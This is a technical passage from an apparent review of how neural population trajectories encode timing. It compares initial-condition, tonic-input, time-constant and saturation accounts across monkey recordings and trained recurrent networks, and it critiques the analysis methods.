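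6. Draw an arrow from each matched state to the one for the next longer interval, and measure the angle between successive arrows. Small angles mean that the trajectories lie roughly in a row.

All five trajectories moved at similar speeds just after the second flash. The trajectories for short intervals then sped up relative to the reference, while those for long intervals slowed down. The signed distances followed the order of the intervals, and the angles stayed below 90° for most of the trial. Remington and colleagues argue from this arrangement that the initial condition sets the speed within a context.

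Some of these measurements are stronger evidence than others. Because the trials were sorted by duration, trajectories that start and end near the same states must have average slopes close to the ratio of their durations. The slopes are more useful for finding when the speeds diverge. The signs of the outermost trajectories are fixed by definition, so only the second and fourth can fall on the wrong side of the reference. If the five trajectories had no order, both would still fall on the correct side about one time in six. The angles are better evidence of order, though their chance level has to be estimated carefully.

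### Projecting separations onto a trained direction

Goudar and Buonomano asked whether trajectories at new speeds separate in the same direction as trajectories at trained speeds. Their procedure does not search for nearest points:

1. Align each warped trial with the unwarped one by position in the word, so that the halfway point of one matches the halfway point of the other.
2. At each aligned moment, subtract the unwarped state from the warped state. The result is a separation vector.
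3. Scale the separation vectors for the trained warp factor of 0.7 to length 1. These give a direction for fast speech at each moment. The vectors for the trained warp factor of 1.4 do the same for slow speech.
4. Project the other separations onto these directions, for example the separation at warp factor 0.5 onto the direction found at 0.7.
5. Divide the variance of the projected separations by the variance of the full separations.

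A ratio near 1 means that, at any moment, the separations for different speeds lie along one line, though that line can turn as the word goes on. Goudar and Buonomano applied the test separately to the input and recurrent components and report that the results support parallel trajectories. They reached the same conclusion for the network they trained by gradient descent.

### Arrangements that pass one test and fail another

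Adding an even faster trial to the half-circle example shows how the tests differ. Each trial follows a half-circle of radius 1. The two numbers for each trial are its displacements from the reference along two axes perpendicular to the plane of the circle. States are matched at the same point on the half-circle.

| Arrangement | Fast trial | Faster trial | Distance constant? | Angle between successive separations | Share of the faster trial's separation along the fast trial's direction |
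|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even stack | (0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | Yes | 0° | 100% |
| Wrong order | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0) | Yes | 180° | 100% |
| Sharp bend | (0.4, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) | Yes | 81° | 20% |
| Converging | (0.4, 0) shrinking to (0.04, 0) | (0.8, 0) shrinking to (0.08, 0) | No | 0° | 100% |

In the second row, the faster trial lies between the fast trial and the reference, so the trajectories are out of order. The projected share is still 100%, because it measures only whether the separations lie on the same line. The projected values keep their size and sign, so plotting them would show the wrong order. In the third row, the angle passes a 90° criterion even though the separation at the new speed lies mostly in a new direction. In the last row, only the distance test fails.

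Velocity directions add little here. They match exactly in the first three rows, and in the last row the fast trial's velocity differs from the reference's by only about 7°. Comparing them would detect diverging paths but not the order in which paths are stacked.

### Why trajectories at different speeds must separate

Since a change of tonic input cannot make a network retrace a curved path at a different speed, the fast and slow paths must lie apart. The network equation also shows what a separated path needs. Suppose a slow trial passes through states $\mathbf{x}$ with velocity $\mathbf{v}$. A fast trial has a tonic input that differs by $\Delta\mathbf{y}$, and it follows the same path displaced by a constant $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, at $\alpha$ times the velocity. Subtracting the slow trial's equation from the fast trial's gives

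$$(\alpha-1)\,\tau\,\mathbf{v} = W^I\Delta\mathbf{y} - \boldsymbol{\delta} + W^R\big[\tanh(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-\tanh(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is zero, the right-hand side is constant, so the path must be straight. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is nonzero, the last term can vary along the path, because the same shift changes a unit's firing rate more where its tanh curve is steep than where it is flat. In a linear network, the last term would be $W^R\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which is also constant. A linear network therefore cannot follow two curved paths at different speeds if the paths are separated by a constant displacement.

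The same conclusion holds for warped speech, for a different reason. Halfway through a word, the network receives the same sound in the slow and fast versions. If the two trials were also in the same state at that point, they would have the same velocity, so one could not be moving at half the speed of the other. Therefore, no network obeying the equation can exactly match Goudar and Buonomano's time-scaled training targets at more than one speed.

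The required separation can be small. For the displaced state to move at half the reference velocity under the same input, its drive must differ from the reference drive by half that velocity. With the initial random weights, which had a gain of 1.6, displacing the state changes the recurrent signals by at most about 3.2 times the length of the displacement. The leak adds at most 1 times that length, bringing the total to about 4.2. The displacement must therefore be at least 0.5/4.2, or about 12%, of the distance the reference state travels in one 25-millisecond time constant. A larger separation needs some other explanation, such as the direct effect of the input or the way the network was trained.

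Trajectories can show an orderly separation and a shared direction without learning. The two unconnected leaky units driven by a rotating input follow concentric circles that are larger for slower inputs, so the circles lie in order of speed and nearest points stay a constant distance apart. The pair also passes the projection test. If $\omega\tau = 1$ at the original speed, the direction found at a warp factor of 0.7 captures 98% of the squared separation at 0.5, and the direction found at 1.4 captures 98% at 2.

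Tonic inputs produce an even simpler offset. Once the input component has settled, its values at two input levels differ by $W^I\Delta\mathbf{y}$, which keeps the same length and direction for the rest of the trial. The full state may not keep a constant offset, because the recurrent signals also differ. Hardy and colleagues note that in an untrained chaotic network, any change in the input produces a drastically different trajectory. Trajectories that stay side by side for several seconds in such a network are therefore better evidence of learning than the same pattern in weakly connected units. In either case, the relevant control is an untrained network that receives the same inputs.

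### Stacked loops and trajectory tangling

The need for separation is easy to see in rhythmic movements, because the state repeats the same loop. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 50 units to reproduce the muscle activity of monkeys turning a hand pedal at eight speeds, from about 0.8 to 2.1 turns a second. The level of a constant input specified the speed. Of the 100 networks trained, 96 learned the task, and in all of these each speed had its own stable, roughly elliptical loop. The loops for different speeds were stacked along another direction.

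Saxena and colleagues explain the stack in terms of tangling, which is high when two similar states have very different velocities:

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\|\dot{\mathbf{x}}_t-\dot{\mathbf{x}}_{t'}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}_{t'}\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to a tenth of the variance of the states, prevents division by zero. Tangling across speeds is computed with $t$ from one speed and $t'$ from all the others. Suppose two trials follow the same circle of radius 1 at speeds of 1 and 2. Where they share a state, their velocities differ by 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so $Q$ is 10. Moving the circles 0.4 apart lowers $Q$ to about 3.8. A network with high tangling is fragile, because a little noise can push the state to where the velocity is quite different.

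The stack also depended on the type of input. When each speed had its own input channel, the networks never stacked their loops in order. With a simple rhythmic input, only some networks did. The regular stack is therefore at least partly due to the graded input, and performing a task at several speeds does not guarantee it.

Recordings of 49 neurons in one monkey's motor cortex and 52 in another's showed the same arrangement. The direction that best separated the speeds accounted for only 4.9% and 4.4% of the variance, so a plot of the first two principal components could easily hide the stack. To measure the distances between loops, Saxena and colleagues matched states by pedal position, which avoids searching for nearest points. No loop came close to the reference loop at any pedal position, and the distance generally grew with the difference in speed. They repeated the measurement with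 other speeds as the reference, because two loops equally far from one reference may be far apart or coincide.

The loops are not strictly parallel, because their planes tilt gradually as speed changes. The slowest loop's two leading components captured more than 75% of its own variance but only about 40% of the fastest loop's. The tilt also helps keep the loops apart.

To test whether separation mattered, Saxena and colleagues constructed artificial data in which every speed followed one recorded path, with simulated spikes to reproduce the noise of real recordings. Tangling across speeds rose, as it did when they removed the separation and tilt from the real data. Separation therefore keeps tangling low in these recordings, but this does not identify how the motor cortex controls speed. Saxena and colleagues say that the stacked loops are not evidence for a specific computation. High tangling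 between speeds would not rule out recurrent control either, because a change in tonic input can give the same state two different velocities.

### Loops, noise and converging paths

Nearest-point matching can fail when a path passes close to itself. Suppose a reference path passes through a region twice, at position 0 early in the trial and at position 0.5 later. The fast path is displaced by 0.3 in the same direction, so its two passes are at 0.3 and 0.8. The later reference pass is 0.2 from the fast path's early pass and 0.3 from its later one, so the search wrongly matches it to the early pass and the matched time jumps backwards. In a repeating movement, every lap is an almost equally good match.

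KiNeT is vulnerable to this because it searches the whole trajectory separately for each reference state and does not require the matched times to increase. The full distance matrix helps reveal the problem, because a second close pass appears as a second band of small distances. A researcher can also limit each search to times near the previous match, or match by phase as Saxena and colleagues did.

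Noise keeps the nearest distance between two trials above zero even when they follow the same path. With 100 units and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, for example, two measurements of the same state are about 1.4 apart. In a noisy recording, a nonzero nearest distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distance between two halves of the data from the same condition.

The angles between separations are hard to interpret when trajectories converge. As the monkeys' eye movement approached, the five trajectories came together and the angles moved towards 90°. Remington and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the estimated firing rates, which matter more when the trajectories are close. They treat 90° as the value expected of trajectories with no order, so they resampled their trials 100 times and counted how often the angle was consistent with it.

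The baseline for the average angle between successive separations is 120°, not 90°, because successive separations share a point. Three successive states, A, B and C, form a triangle, and the angle between the arrow from A to B and the arrow from B to C is 180° minus the interior angle at B. The three interior angles add up to 180°, so if each state is equally likely to be in the middle, the interior angle at B averages 60° and the angle between the arrows averages 120°. This is exact in any number of dimensions for any set of matched states whose order has been shuffled at random.

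The within-context result is therefore stronger than it appears, since angles below 90° are well below the chance average of 120°. The trajectories may also still be in order when the angles drift towards 90°, because noise widens these angles just as it widens turning angles. If the trajectories are evenly spaced in a row, with distance $d$ between neighbours, the measured angle is about 90° when the total noise variance in each state equals $d^2$. It approaches 120° only when the noise is much larger than the spacing.

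The baseline matters more when the angle is above 90°. Remington and colleagues also sorted the trajectories from both contexts into one sequence by produced interval. They found angles above 90° and concluded that the combined set had no orderly relation to the interval. However, an angle of 100° would still be smaller than the average for a random order. The right comparison would be with trajectories in shuffled order, and they did shuffle produced intervals when they studied variation between trials with the same target.

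Another of their tests compares a separation vector in one context with the corresponding vector in the other. Here 90° is the correct baseline, because the two vectors share no state and would be at right angles on average if they were unrelated. The measured angles were below 90° throughout the produced interval, which supports the conclusion that the network arranges its trajectories similarly in the two contexts.

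## Inferring what sets the network's timing

To get from the shape and speed of a trajectory to a mechanism, a researcher has to answer three questions in order:

1. Do trials with different intervals follow the same path, at least approximately?
2. If they do, does the interval depend on how fast the state moves or on how far it travels?
3. If it depends on speed, does the speed come from the initial condition, from a tonic input, or from a change in the units themselves?

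Trajectory geometry is good evidence about the path and speed of a network's activity, but much weaker evidence about what sets that speed. The best-known studies explain the speed in different ways.

### A shared path and a changing speed

In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, Wang, Narain and colleagues (2017) trained monkeys to produce an interval of 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash, with either an eye movement or a button press. The color of a cue indicated the interval throughout the trial. They then tested several timing models on 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex. Temporal scaling fitted the neurons' activity best. Absolute timing fitted less well, and models based on ramps or oscillations did worse still. Only 11% of the neurons ramped linearly.

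However, not all of the population's activity scaled. Wang and colleagues scored each direction of activity by how well its time courses matched after stretching, with 1 for a perfect match. The first two principal components scored 0.91 and 0.97, but the third scored 0.20. So trials can share a path in some directions and not in others. They also searched for the directions that scaled best, and in the top three the trajectories for all intervals nearly overlapped. Such a search will find some scaling in any smooth data, so they repeated it on artificial data with the same smoothness, start and end points, dimensionality and correlation between short and long trials. The cortical activity scaled more strongly than the artificial data.

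Within these directions, speed was inversely proportional to the interval, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Part of this result is automatic, because trajectories that share a path have the same length, and average speed is length divided by duration. The result is still informative because Wang and colleagues chose the directions using only the two groups of trials with the most extreme intervals, and the relation held in the other 14.

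To rule out a change in distance, a researcher has to measure path length separately, in the full space and with noise removed. Hardy and colleagues considered whether their networks followed nearby paths at different speeds or distant paths at the same speed. They found offset paths of similar length, so the difference was in speed, although their training targets favored this outcome.

Behavior gives some independent evidence against absolute timing, though it does not show what changes the speed. In the networks that Hardy and colleagues trained, taps at the same absolute time were less variable when they belonged to a faster pattern. The same was true of 25 people who tapped a six-tap pattern at five speeds. A single clock running at a fixed rate would be equally precise at a given time, such as 0.7 seconds, in every pattern.

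### What each mechanism predicts

The network equation separates the possible causes of a speed change quite sharply. Suppose a slow and a fast trial pass through the same state, where the slow trial has velocity $\mathbf{v}$. The difference between their velocities depends on what differs between the trials:

| Difference between the trials | Fast velocity minus slow velocity |
|---|---|
| Initial condition only | Zero |
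| Tonic input differs by $\Delta\mathbf{y}$ | $W^I\Delta\mathbf{y}/\tau$, the same vector at every state |
| Recurrent signals multiplied by $g$ | $(g-1)\,W^R\mathbf{r}/\tau$, parallel to the recurrent drive |
| Time constant divided by $\alpha$ | $(\alpha-1)\,\mathbf{v}$, parallel to the slow velocity |

Changing the time constant is the only way to make a network retrace a curved path at a new speed regardless of its weights. If the input is constant, the path stays exactly the same, because dividing every unit's time constant by the same factor is equivalent to running the whole simulation faster. Multiplying the recurrent signals changes their balance with the leak, which generally changes the path too.

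In recordings from animals, slow and fast trials rarely pass through exactly the same state, and noise makes velocities hard to estimate. Researchers therefore usually compare where the paths lie, which gives less direct evidence.

### The Ready-Set-Go experiment

Remington and colleagues designed their two-flash task to separate the effects of initial conditions and tonic inputs. The flashes, "Ready" and "Set", were separated by one of seven sample intervals, and the target time for the eye movement, "Go", was that interval multiplied by a gain of 1 or 1.5. The gain changed between blocks of about 100 trials, and a visual cue showed it throughout each trial. The animals learned both rules, and each extra second of sample interval lengthened their response by an average of 0.84 seconds at a gain of 1 and 1.2 seconds at a gain of 1.5. Each figure is below the corresponding gain because the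 animals' responses were biased towards the average interval.

The two gains could have affected the recorded units' activity in at least two ways. In one geometry, the initial condition encodes the target interval, so all trajectories form a single set ordered by target. A 0.5-second sample at a gain of 1.5 and a 0.75-second sample at a gain of 1 have the same target, so in the extreme case they would follow the same trajectory. In another geometry, the gain acts as a tonic input, so the trajectories form two sets in different regions of state space, each ordered by interval.

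The angles above 90° in the combined sequence are some evidence against a single ordered set, although a random order would give 120° on average. Remington and colleagues also used KiNeT to compare the two sets:

| Measurement | Result | Alternative it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched times across gains | Rose steadily, with slower movement at a gain of 1.5 | The two sets run in different directions |
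| Angle between corresponding separations in the two sets | Below 90° | The two sets have unrelated arrangements |
| Smallest distance between the sets | Much larger than between two halves of one set | The two sets overlap |
| Angle between the direction separating the gains and the direction separating the intervals | About 90° | The gain simply moves trajectories along the interval direction |

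The distance result is the strongest evidence for two sets. The right angle in the last row is weaker evidence, because two random directions in the ten-dimensional space used for the analysis are, on average, only about 15° from perpendicular. The angle rules out a shared direction but does not show that the brain keeps the two signals separate.

Remington and colleagues conclude that the initial condition sets the speed within each gain and that a tonic input adjusts it between gains. The first conclusion depends heavily on the task design, because a graded tonic input can also produce trajectories ordered by speed, as it did in the networks of Hardy and colleagues and in those described in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*. Remington and colleagues reject that explanation because nothing on the screen indicated the sample interval after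 Set, but they acknowledge that another brain area could have remembered the interval and sent a tonic signal.

Remington and colleagues divided trials with the same sample interval into those with responses shorter and longer than the median. On the longer trials, the state was displaced towards the trajectories for longer sample intervals, and this displacement was already present at Set. The state at Set therefore predicts the response even when the stimuli are identical, as the initial-condition account requires. The state on longer trials also lagged along the path, but this is less informative because slow trials should be behind fast ones at any given moment.

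They found no comparable evidence for the tonic input. On trials with longer responses, neural activity did not shift towards the other gain's trajectories, except along the part of that direction that also separated the intervals. If this gain signal controls speed, random changes in its strength should affect the response. However, a constant visual cue supplied the signal, so it may have varied too little to have a measurable effect. Still, the evidence that it controls speed comes from comparing the two gains, which also differ in whatever else the animals learned about them.

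The end of the trial provides another possible test. The trajectories within each gain came closer together as the eye movement approached. With the same input and units, their velocities should also have become more alike. If two trajectories really merged while their speeds differed, the initial condition could not be the only cause of the difference.

### Testing the method on networks with known inputs

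Recordings from a monkey cannot confirm whether the gain arrives as a tonic input. Remington and colleagues therefore trained networks of 200 units and controlled how each received the gain. Some received it as a constant input throughout the trial. Others received it as a 440-millisecond pulse that ended shortly before Ready, so these networks had to maintain the gain in their own activity. All the networks received brief Ready and Set pulses and learned to produce an output ramp that crossed a threshold at the target time.

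Both kinds of network used initial conditions to set the speed within each gain, but their trajectories were arranged differently. With a tonic input, the trajectories formed two similar sets, and the angles in the combined sequence stayed above 90°. With a transient input, they formed a single set ordered by target interval, with angles below 90°. Remington and colleagues also measured the smallest distance between the two gains at Set, divided by the distance between the shortest-interval and longest-interval trajectories at a gain of 1. This ratio was 0.4 to 1.6 in the tonic networks and 0.003 to 0.04 in the transient ones. The lowest tonic ratio was ten times the highest transient ratio, so the measurement reliably identified the type of input in these networks.

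However, a separation between two sets of trajectories indicates a tonic signal without showing that the signal controls speed. A unit that received the gain input but sent no signals to other units would separate the trajectories, because its activity would differ between gains throughout the trial, yet removing it would not change the timing. The tonic networks did need their gain input, because they had no other information about which gain to use. In the monkeys, the separated activity could include a response to the cue that has no role in timing.

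Two separate sets also do not prove that the tonic signal comes from outside the network. A unit that excites itself strongly enough can stay active long after a brief input ends and affect the other units much as a tonic input would. The transient networks in this experiment did not develop separate sets this way, but networks trained with another method or on another task might.

Temporal scaling is no better as evidence of the type of input. Wang and colleagues trained networks on their own task with a tonic cue whose strength specified the interval, and the networks' activity scaled. It also scaled when they gave the cue only briefly.

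### How a tonic input changes the speed

Knowing that a tonic input controls a network's speed does not explain how it does so. In the networks they trained, Hardy and colleagues found that less than 1% of the variance within a trial lay along the input axis at every speed. The input pushes the state only along this axis, where the state hardly moves, so the recurrent and decay drives must almost exactly cancel the push. The input therefore holds the state at a particular level along the axis, and that level differs between speeds. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a stronger input pushes the state harder along its path.

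Hardy and colleagues then measured the drives. In networks trained at two speeds, the length of the total drive, which is the linear speed, grew in proportion to the speed input. This did not happen in untrained networks or networks trained at one speed. The lengths of the recurrent and decay drives did not scale with speed, even after the researchers removed the part along the input axis. The angle between these two drives was always obtuse, so they largely opposed each other, but it was smaller at higher speeds, so they cancelled less and the total drive was longer.

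A small example shows how this works. Ignore the input axis and let the decay drive be (−1, 0) in both trials:

| | Recurrent drive | Length of recurrent drive | Angle between drives | Total drive | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trial | (1, 0.1) | 1.005 | 174° | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Fast trial | (1, 0.4) | 1.077 | 158° | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |

The speed quadruples, although the recurrent drive is only 7% longer and the angle is only 16° smaller. Most of the recurrent drive cancels the decay, and only the small remainder moves the state.

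The example also shows why we should expect this result. Away from the input axis, the velocity is the sum of the recurrent drive and the decay drive, $-\mathbf{x}/\tau$. If the state moves only a short distance in each time constant compared with its distance from the origin, the two drives must be nearly equal and opposite. If the speed then rises while the activity stays about the same size, the angle has to shrink. This would be true of any slow network that obeys the equation, whatever causes the change in speed. The angle could be calculated from the trajectory, the time constant and the direction of the input, without knowing the recurrent weights.

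The drive analysis therefore rules out a direct push from the input and a proportional increase in the recurrent signals, but it does not explain why the recurrent signals point in a slightly different direction when the input changes. The most likely reason is that moving the state along the input axis puts each unit on a different part of its tanh curve. Hardy and colleagues also trained networks in which a stronger input slowed the activity instead of speeding it up, so the direction of the effect depends on the learned weights. The slowdown after a mid-trial drop in the input supports the view that the state's level along the input axis controls the speed.

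### Saturation as a speed control

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation. In their networks, the cue holds the state at a resting point until the Set pulse pushes it away, and it then travels towards a second resting point. The network responds when its output crosses a threshold. Stronger cues produced longer intervals and pushed the units towards saturation, the flat ends of their response curves, where a change in input barely changes a unit's output. The units then respond more weakly to each other, and Wang and colleagues argue that this slows the network.

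They illustrate the idea with two units that inhibit each other and receive the same input. Between the pair's two resting points is a balanced state that it tends to leave, because when one unit gains a slight advantage it suppresses the other and the advantage grows. A short calculation shows how saturation affects this. Let $w$ be the strength of the inhibition, $s$ the slope of the response curve at the balanced state, and $d$ the difference between the two activities. For small differences,

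$$\tau\frac{dd}{dt} = (ws - 1)\,d$$

With $w = 2$ and a slope of 0.75, the difference grows at a rate of $0.5/\tau$. If a stronger input lowers the slope to 0.625, the rate falls to $0.25/\tau$. Reducing the slope by one-sixth therefore halves the speed at which the pair leaves the balanced state.

Saturation can also speed up a network, as it did in the single self-exciting unit. Recurrent signals in that unit delay the decay of activity, so the unit runs faster when saturation weakens them. In the inhibiting pair, recurrent signals drive the state away from balance, so weakening them slows the pair down. Whether saturation slows a large network therefore depends on whether decay or movement away from balance takes up most of the interval.

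In the full networks, Wang and colleagues found that stronger inputs shrank the eigenvalues near the second resting point. These eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or fade. They compared this with a linear system, $\tau\dot{X} = gAX$, in which a smaller $g$ slows every pattern of activity equally. Reducing $g$ from 1 to 0.57 makes everything take 1.75 times as long. But that system has no separate leak. In a network with a leak, saturation weakens the recurrent signals but not the leak, so some patterns can slow down while others speed up.

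Saturation of the whole population also seems unlikely to explain speed control in the networks that Hardy and colleagues trained. Their speed input reached the units through random weights with an average of zero, so it raised the activity of about half the units and lowered that of the rest. Suppose two units have an activity of 1, where tanh has a slope of 0.42. If the input raises one by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.3, their slopes become 0.26 and 0.63, and the average stays close to 0.42. In such a network, the input would have to control speed by changing the slopes of particular units rather than by reducing slopes overall. Measuring the average slope at each input level would show whether a network relies on general saturation or on more selective changes.

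The evidence from the brain is suggestive. Wang and colleagues predicted from their networks that the level of cortical activity should vary with the interval in the directions that scale least, and their recordings showed that it did. However, the cue's color also indicated the interval, so neurons that merely responded to color could have contributed. Wang and colleagues also recorded from the part of the thalamus that projects to this cortical region and found much less scaling there. Stine and Jazayeri describe the thalamic activity as a tonic signal whose level depends on the cue, which makes it a plausible source of the speed input. Wang and colleagues left the source open because other cortical areas or neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) could also supply this input.

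A tonic input can also control speed by changing the balance between two groups of units. In *Dynamic control of sequential retrieval speed in networks with heterogeneous learning rules*, Gillett and Brunel (2024) simulated 80,000 units that had stored a sequence of 16 activity patterns. Half the units had learned connections that speed up the sequence by leading from each pattern to the next, while the other half had learned connections that slow it by sustaining the current pattern. When a strong negative input silenced the sustaining units, the network ran through the sequence in about 160 milliseconds, or one time constant per pattern. With a weaker negative input to those units, the sequence took more than twice as long, and other input levels slowed it about fourfold.

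In that network, the speed depends on two inputs, so different combinations can produce the same speed but place the trajectories in different positions. The trajectories therefore need not be ordered by speed along any single axis. To support this account, we would need to show from the network's connections that some units mainly sustain the current pattern while others move the network to the next.

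### A change in the time constant

In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) favor a change in the units themselves. They analyzed 13 sets of recordings, each with 24 to 95 neurons, from the motor and premotor cortex of three monkeys that were reaching for a series of targets at their own pace. They grouped the reaches by direction and by duration, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

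Reaches in the same direction produced nearly the same neural path whatever their duration. Once stretched to a common length, trajectories for different durations had an average $R^2$ of 0.64 with each other. Two random halves of the data for the same direction and duration reached only 0.72, which is roughly the best that noise allows, while different directions gave −0.33. Paths for different durations were also no farther apart than those random halves. Colins Rodriguez and colleagues then estimated a trajectory's duration by comparing its speed with a reference trajectory's, with an average error under 10%.

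This differs from the stacked loops in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, where pedalling speed displaced and tilted the path. Colins Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the brain may treat repeated cycling and single reaches differently. They cannot rule out some effect of speed on the path, but they say the effect of direction is much larger.

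Two features of their analysis would make a small offset hard to find. First, the range of neural speeds was narrow. They treated the fastest reaches as lasting 300 milliseconds and the slowest as lasting 600, but the trajectories also included 450 to 500 milliseconds of activity before and after the movement, so the slowest trajectories lasted only about 1.4 times as long as the fastest. Second, they compared the paths in just enough principal components to explain 80% of the variance. In the pedalling study, the direction that best separated the speeds explained less than 5% of the variance, and a direction that small could easily fall in the discarded 20%. A search specifically for directions related to duration, using a different method, found that they explained 3.5% of the variance on average and that the trajectories hardly separated along them, so any offset was probably small.

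To show how a network could follow the same path at different speeds, Colins Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 200 units with time constants of 160, 200 and 240 milliseconds. Larger time constants gave slower trajectories of much the same shape. The equation almost guarantees this, since under constant input a change in the time constant only rescales time. The shapes did not match exactly because the input had a fixed time course. The simulation therefore demonstrates that the mechanism would work, which is how they present it. They did not measure whether time constants in the motor cortex change with the speed of a reach, and they suggest that neuromodulators or a saturating tonic input could have a similar effect.

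The time-constant and tonic-input accounts can both be right, since the experiments involved different brain areas and tasks. Within one experiment, the clearest way to separate them is to look for an offset between speeds that lasts throughout the trial. A tonic input should produce an offset that grows with the difference in input level. A change in the time constant alone should leave none, even along the direction that best separates the speeds. The analysis needs enough dimensions to capture a small offset and enough trials to distinguish it from noise. Directly measuring how quickly single units respond would also help, because a longer time constant slows each unit's own leak, while a tonic input leaves it unchanged.

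### From geometry to mechanism

| Observed geometry | Mechanisms it leaves open | Measurement that would narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| Paths coincide within noise; speeds differ | Changed time constant; tonic input with an offset too small to detect | Offset along the direction that best separates the speeds |
| One set of paths in order of speed | Initial condition; graded tonic input | Input during the timed period; velocities where paths come close |
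| Two similar sets, separated throughout | Tonic input that controls speed; tonic signal with no role in timing; activity the network sustains after a brief cue | Whether small changes in the separating activity alter the interval |
| Paths merge but speeds still differ | Tonic input; changed time constant or recurrent strength | Whether the velocity difference is constant, parallel to the recurrent drive or parallel to the velocity |
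| Similar speeds; slower trials take longer paths | Filtering of a time-varying input; initial condition; tonic input | The same measurements in the input component and in untrained networks |
| Unrelated paths | Separate initial conditions or inputs for each interval | Response to an intermediate cue |

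## Telling a timing signal from drift, smoothing and projection artefacts

A trajectory reveals a network's timing mechanism only if its shape comes from the way the network keeps time, and often it doesn't. A decoder can learn to read time from any activity that changes steadily, whatever the cause, because each moment has a distinct state. PCA can turn random drift into a smooth arc. Averaging trials, or stretching them to a common length, can make activity look temporally scaled when it is not.

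### Decoding time from activity that isn't a clock

Elapsed time can be decoded from a single leaky unit relaxing after a cue, even without any training. If the unit's activity $x$ starts at 1 and decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, the elapsed time is $-\tau\ln x$. When the state moves at speed $v$ and noise varies it by $\sigma$ along its path between trials, the decoded time is off by roughly $\sigma/v$. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds and $\sigma = 0.01$, the error grows from about 1.4 milliseconds at 50 milliseconds after the cue to about 74 milliseconds at 250.

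In *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020) decoded elapsed time from recordings of monkeys in four tasks. They divided the activity into 100-millisecond bins, trained a linear classifier to tell each pair of bins apart, and tested it on other trials. Even a stationary neural state jitters, so its measured speed is never zero, but a classifier tested on new trials detects only changes that repeat across trials.

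| Task | Timing required? | Time decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two vibrations 3 or 6 s apart | No | Works only for moments roughly half a second apart or more |
| Wait 1.5 s after a picture for a possible reward | No | Near chance once the initial response has faded |
| Reproduce an interval | Yes | More precise |
| Judge which of two stimuli lasted longer | Yes | More precise |

Sample size does not explain the difference, because the interval-reproduction data had only 48 neurons, compared with 160 and 139 for the two vibration delays. A longer analysis window also raises the error expected by chance. Halfway through a window of length $W$, uniform guessing gives a typical error of $W/\sqrt{12}$, which is 0.29 seconds for a one-second window and 1.7 seconds for a six-second one. Cueva and colleagues therefore estimated chance separately for each task by randomising the time labels.

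They also trained recurrent networks on the vibration task. A network that only had to compare the vibrations settled at a fixed point that stored the first frequency, and elapsed time could not be decoded from its activity after the initial transient. Networks matched the monkeys' slowly changing activity only when they had an extra output that predicted when the second vibration would arrive. So the monkeys may well have been timing the delay, although the task did not require it.

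Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, tested this more systematically with networks of 256 units. Some had to remember a location and respond after an interval they had just measured. Others had to remember the location over a fixed delay and respond as soon as it ended. Bi and Zhou measured the share of variance that depends on time alone:

$$p_t = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{i,t}\big(\langle r_i(t,x)\rangle_x\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_{i,t,x}\big(r_i(t,x)\big)}$$

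where $r_i(t,x)$ is the rate of unit $i$ at time $t$ for location $x$, and the angle brackets average over locations. The share was larger in the networks that had to time something, but it was not zero in the others. It was also below the 75% or more that other researchers had found in monkeys doing tasks without a timing demand.

In networks that did not need to track time, the share of variance due to time ($p_t$) increased with a more complex task, greater overlap between sensory inputs, additional training on a timing task, and a delay of predictable length. The effect of overlap is partly arithmetic. If time and location each contribute a variance of 3, $p_t$ is 50%. If overlapping inputs cut the location variance to 1, $p_t$ rises to 75% although the time signal hasn't changed. Because a predictable delay also raises $p_t$, a control network without a timing demand needs a delay of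 variable length.

Bi and Zhou also trained networks to measure an interval of 600 to 1,200 milliseconds between two pulses and reproduce it later. During measurement, the trajectories for all intervals overlapped almost completely, which was inevitable because short and long trials are identical until the second pulse arrives. The overlap is therefore not evidence of how the network controls its speed. During reproduction, when the network had already received both pulses, a three-dimensional subspace with a scaling index of 0.98 (98% of its variance fits temporal scaling) held about 43% of the total variance. This scaling is more informative because the task did not guarantee it.

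### Low dimensionality and ramps

To distinguish ramps from more complex dynamics, Cueva and colleagues calculated cumulative dimensionality, the number of dimensions the trajectory has occupied from the start of the delay up to each moment. This number stays at one for a pure ramp. It rises linearly for a random network trained to repeat one of its own chaotic trajectories, because the activity keeps entering new dimensions. In all four monkey tasks, it rose quickly for about 500 milliseconds and then grew very slowly or levelled off.

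Subtracting each neuron's best-fitting straight line from every trial reduced time decoding to near chance in the recordings and the task-trained networks, but decoding stayed accurate in the stabilised random network. Most of the decodable time information in the recordings and task-trained networks was therefore in the linear trends. The result is weaker evidence for a dedicated ramping mechanism, because almost any slow change looks linear over a short enough window. For example, a straight line accounts for 98.6% of the variance of half a cosine cycle, so subtracting it would remove most of a slow oscillation too.

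There is still a good functional argument for low-dimensional activity. Cueva and colleagues trained a classifier to read out the expected reward from activity at one moment of the delay, and it worked almost perfectly at other moments. In the stabilised random network, a classifier trained at one moment performed at chance at others. A brain that relied on activity like that network's would have to relearn its readout whenever the delay changed. The drawback of low-dimensional activity is that a linear readout cannot pick out an arbitrary moment along a straight path, although it can detect the end, which is often enough for a timed response.

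### What PCA does to a random walk

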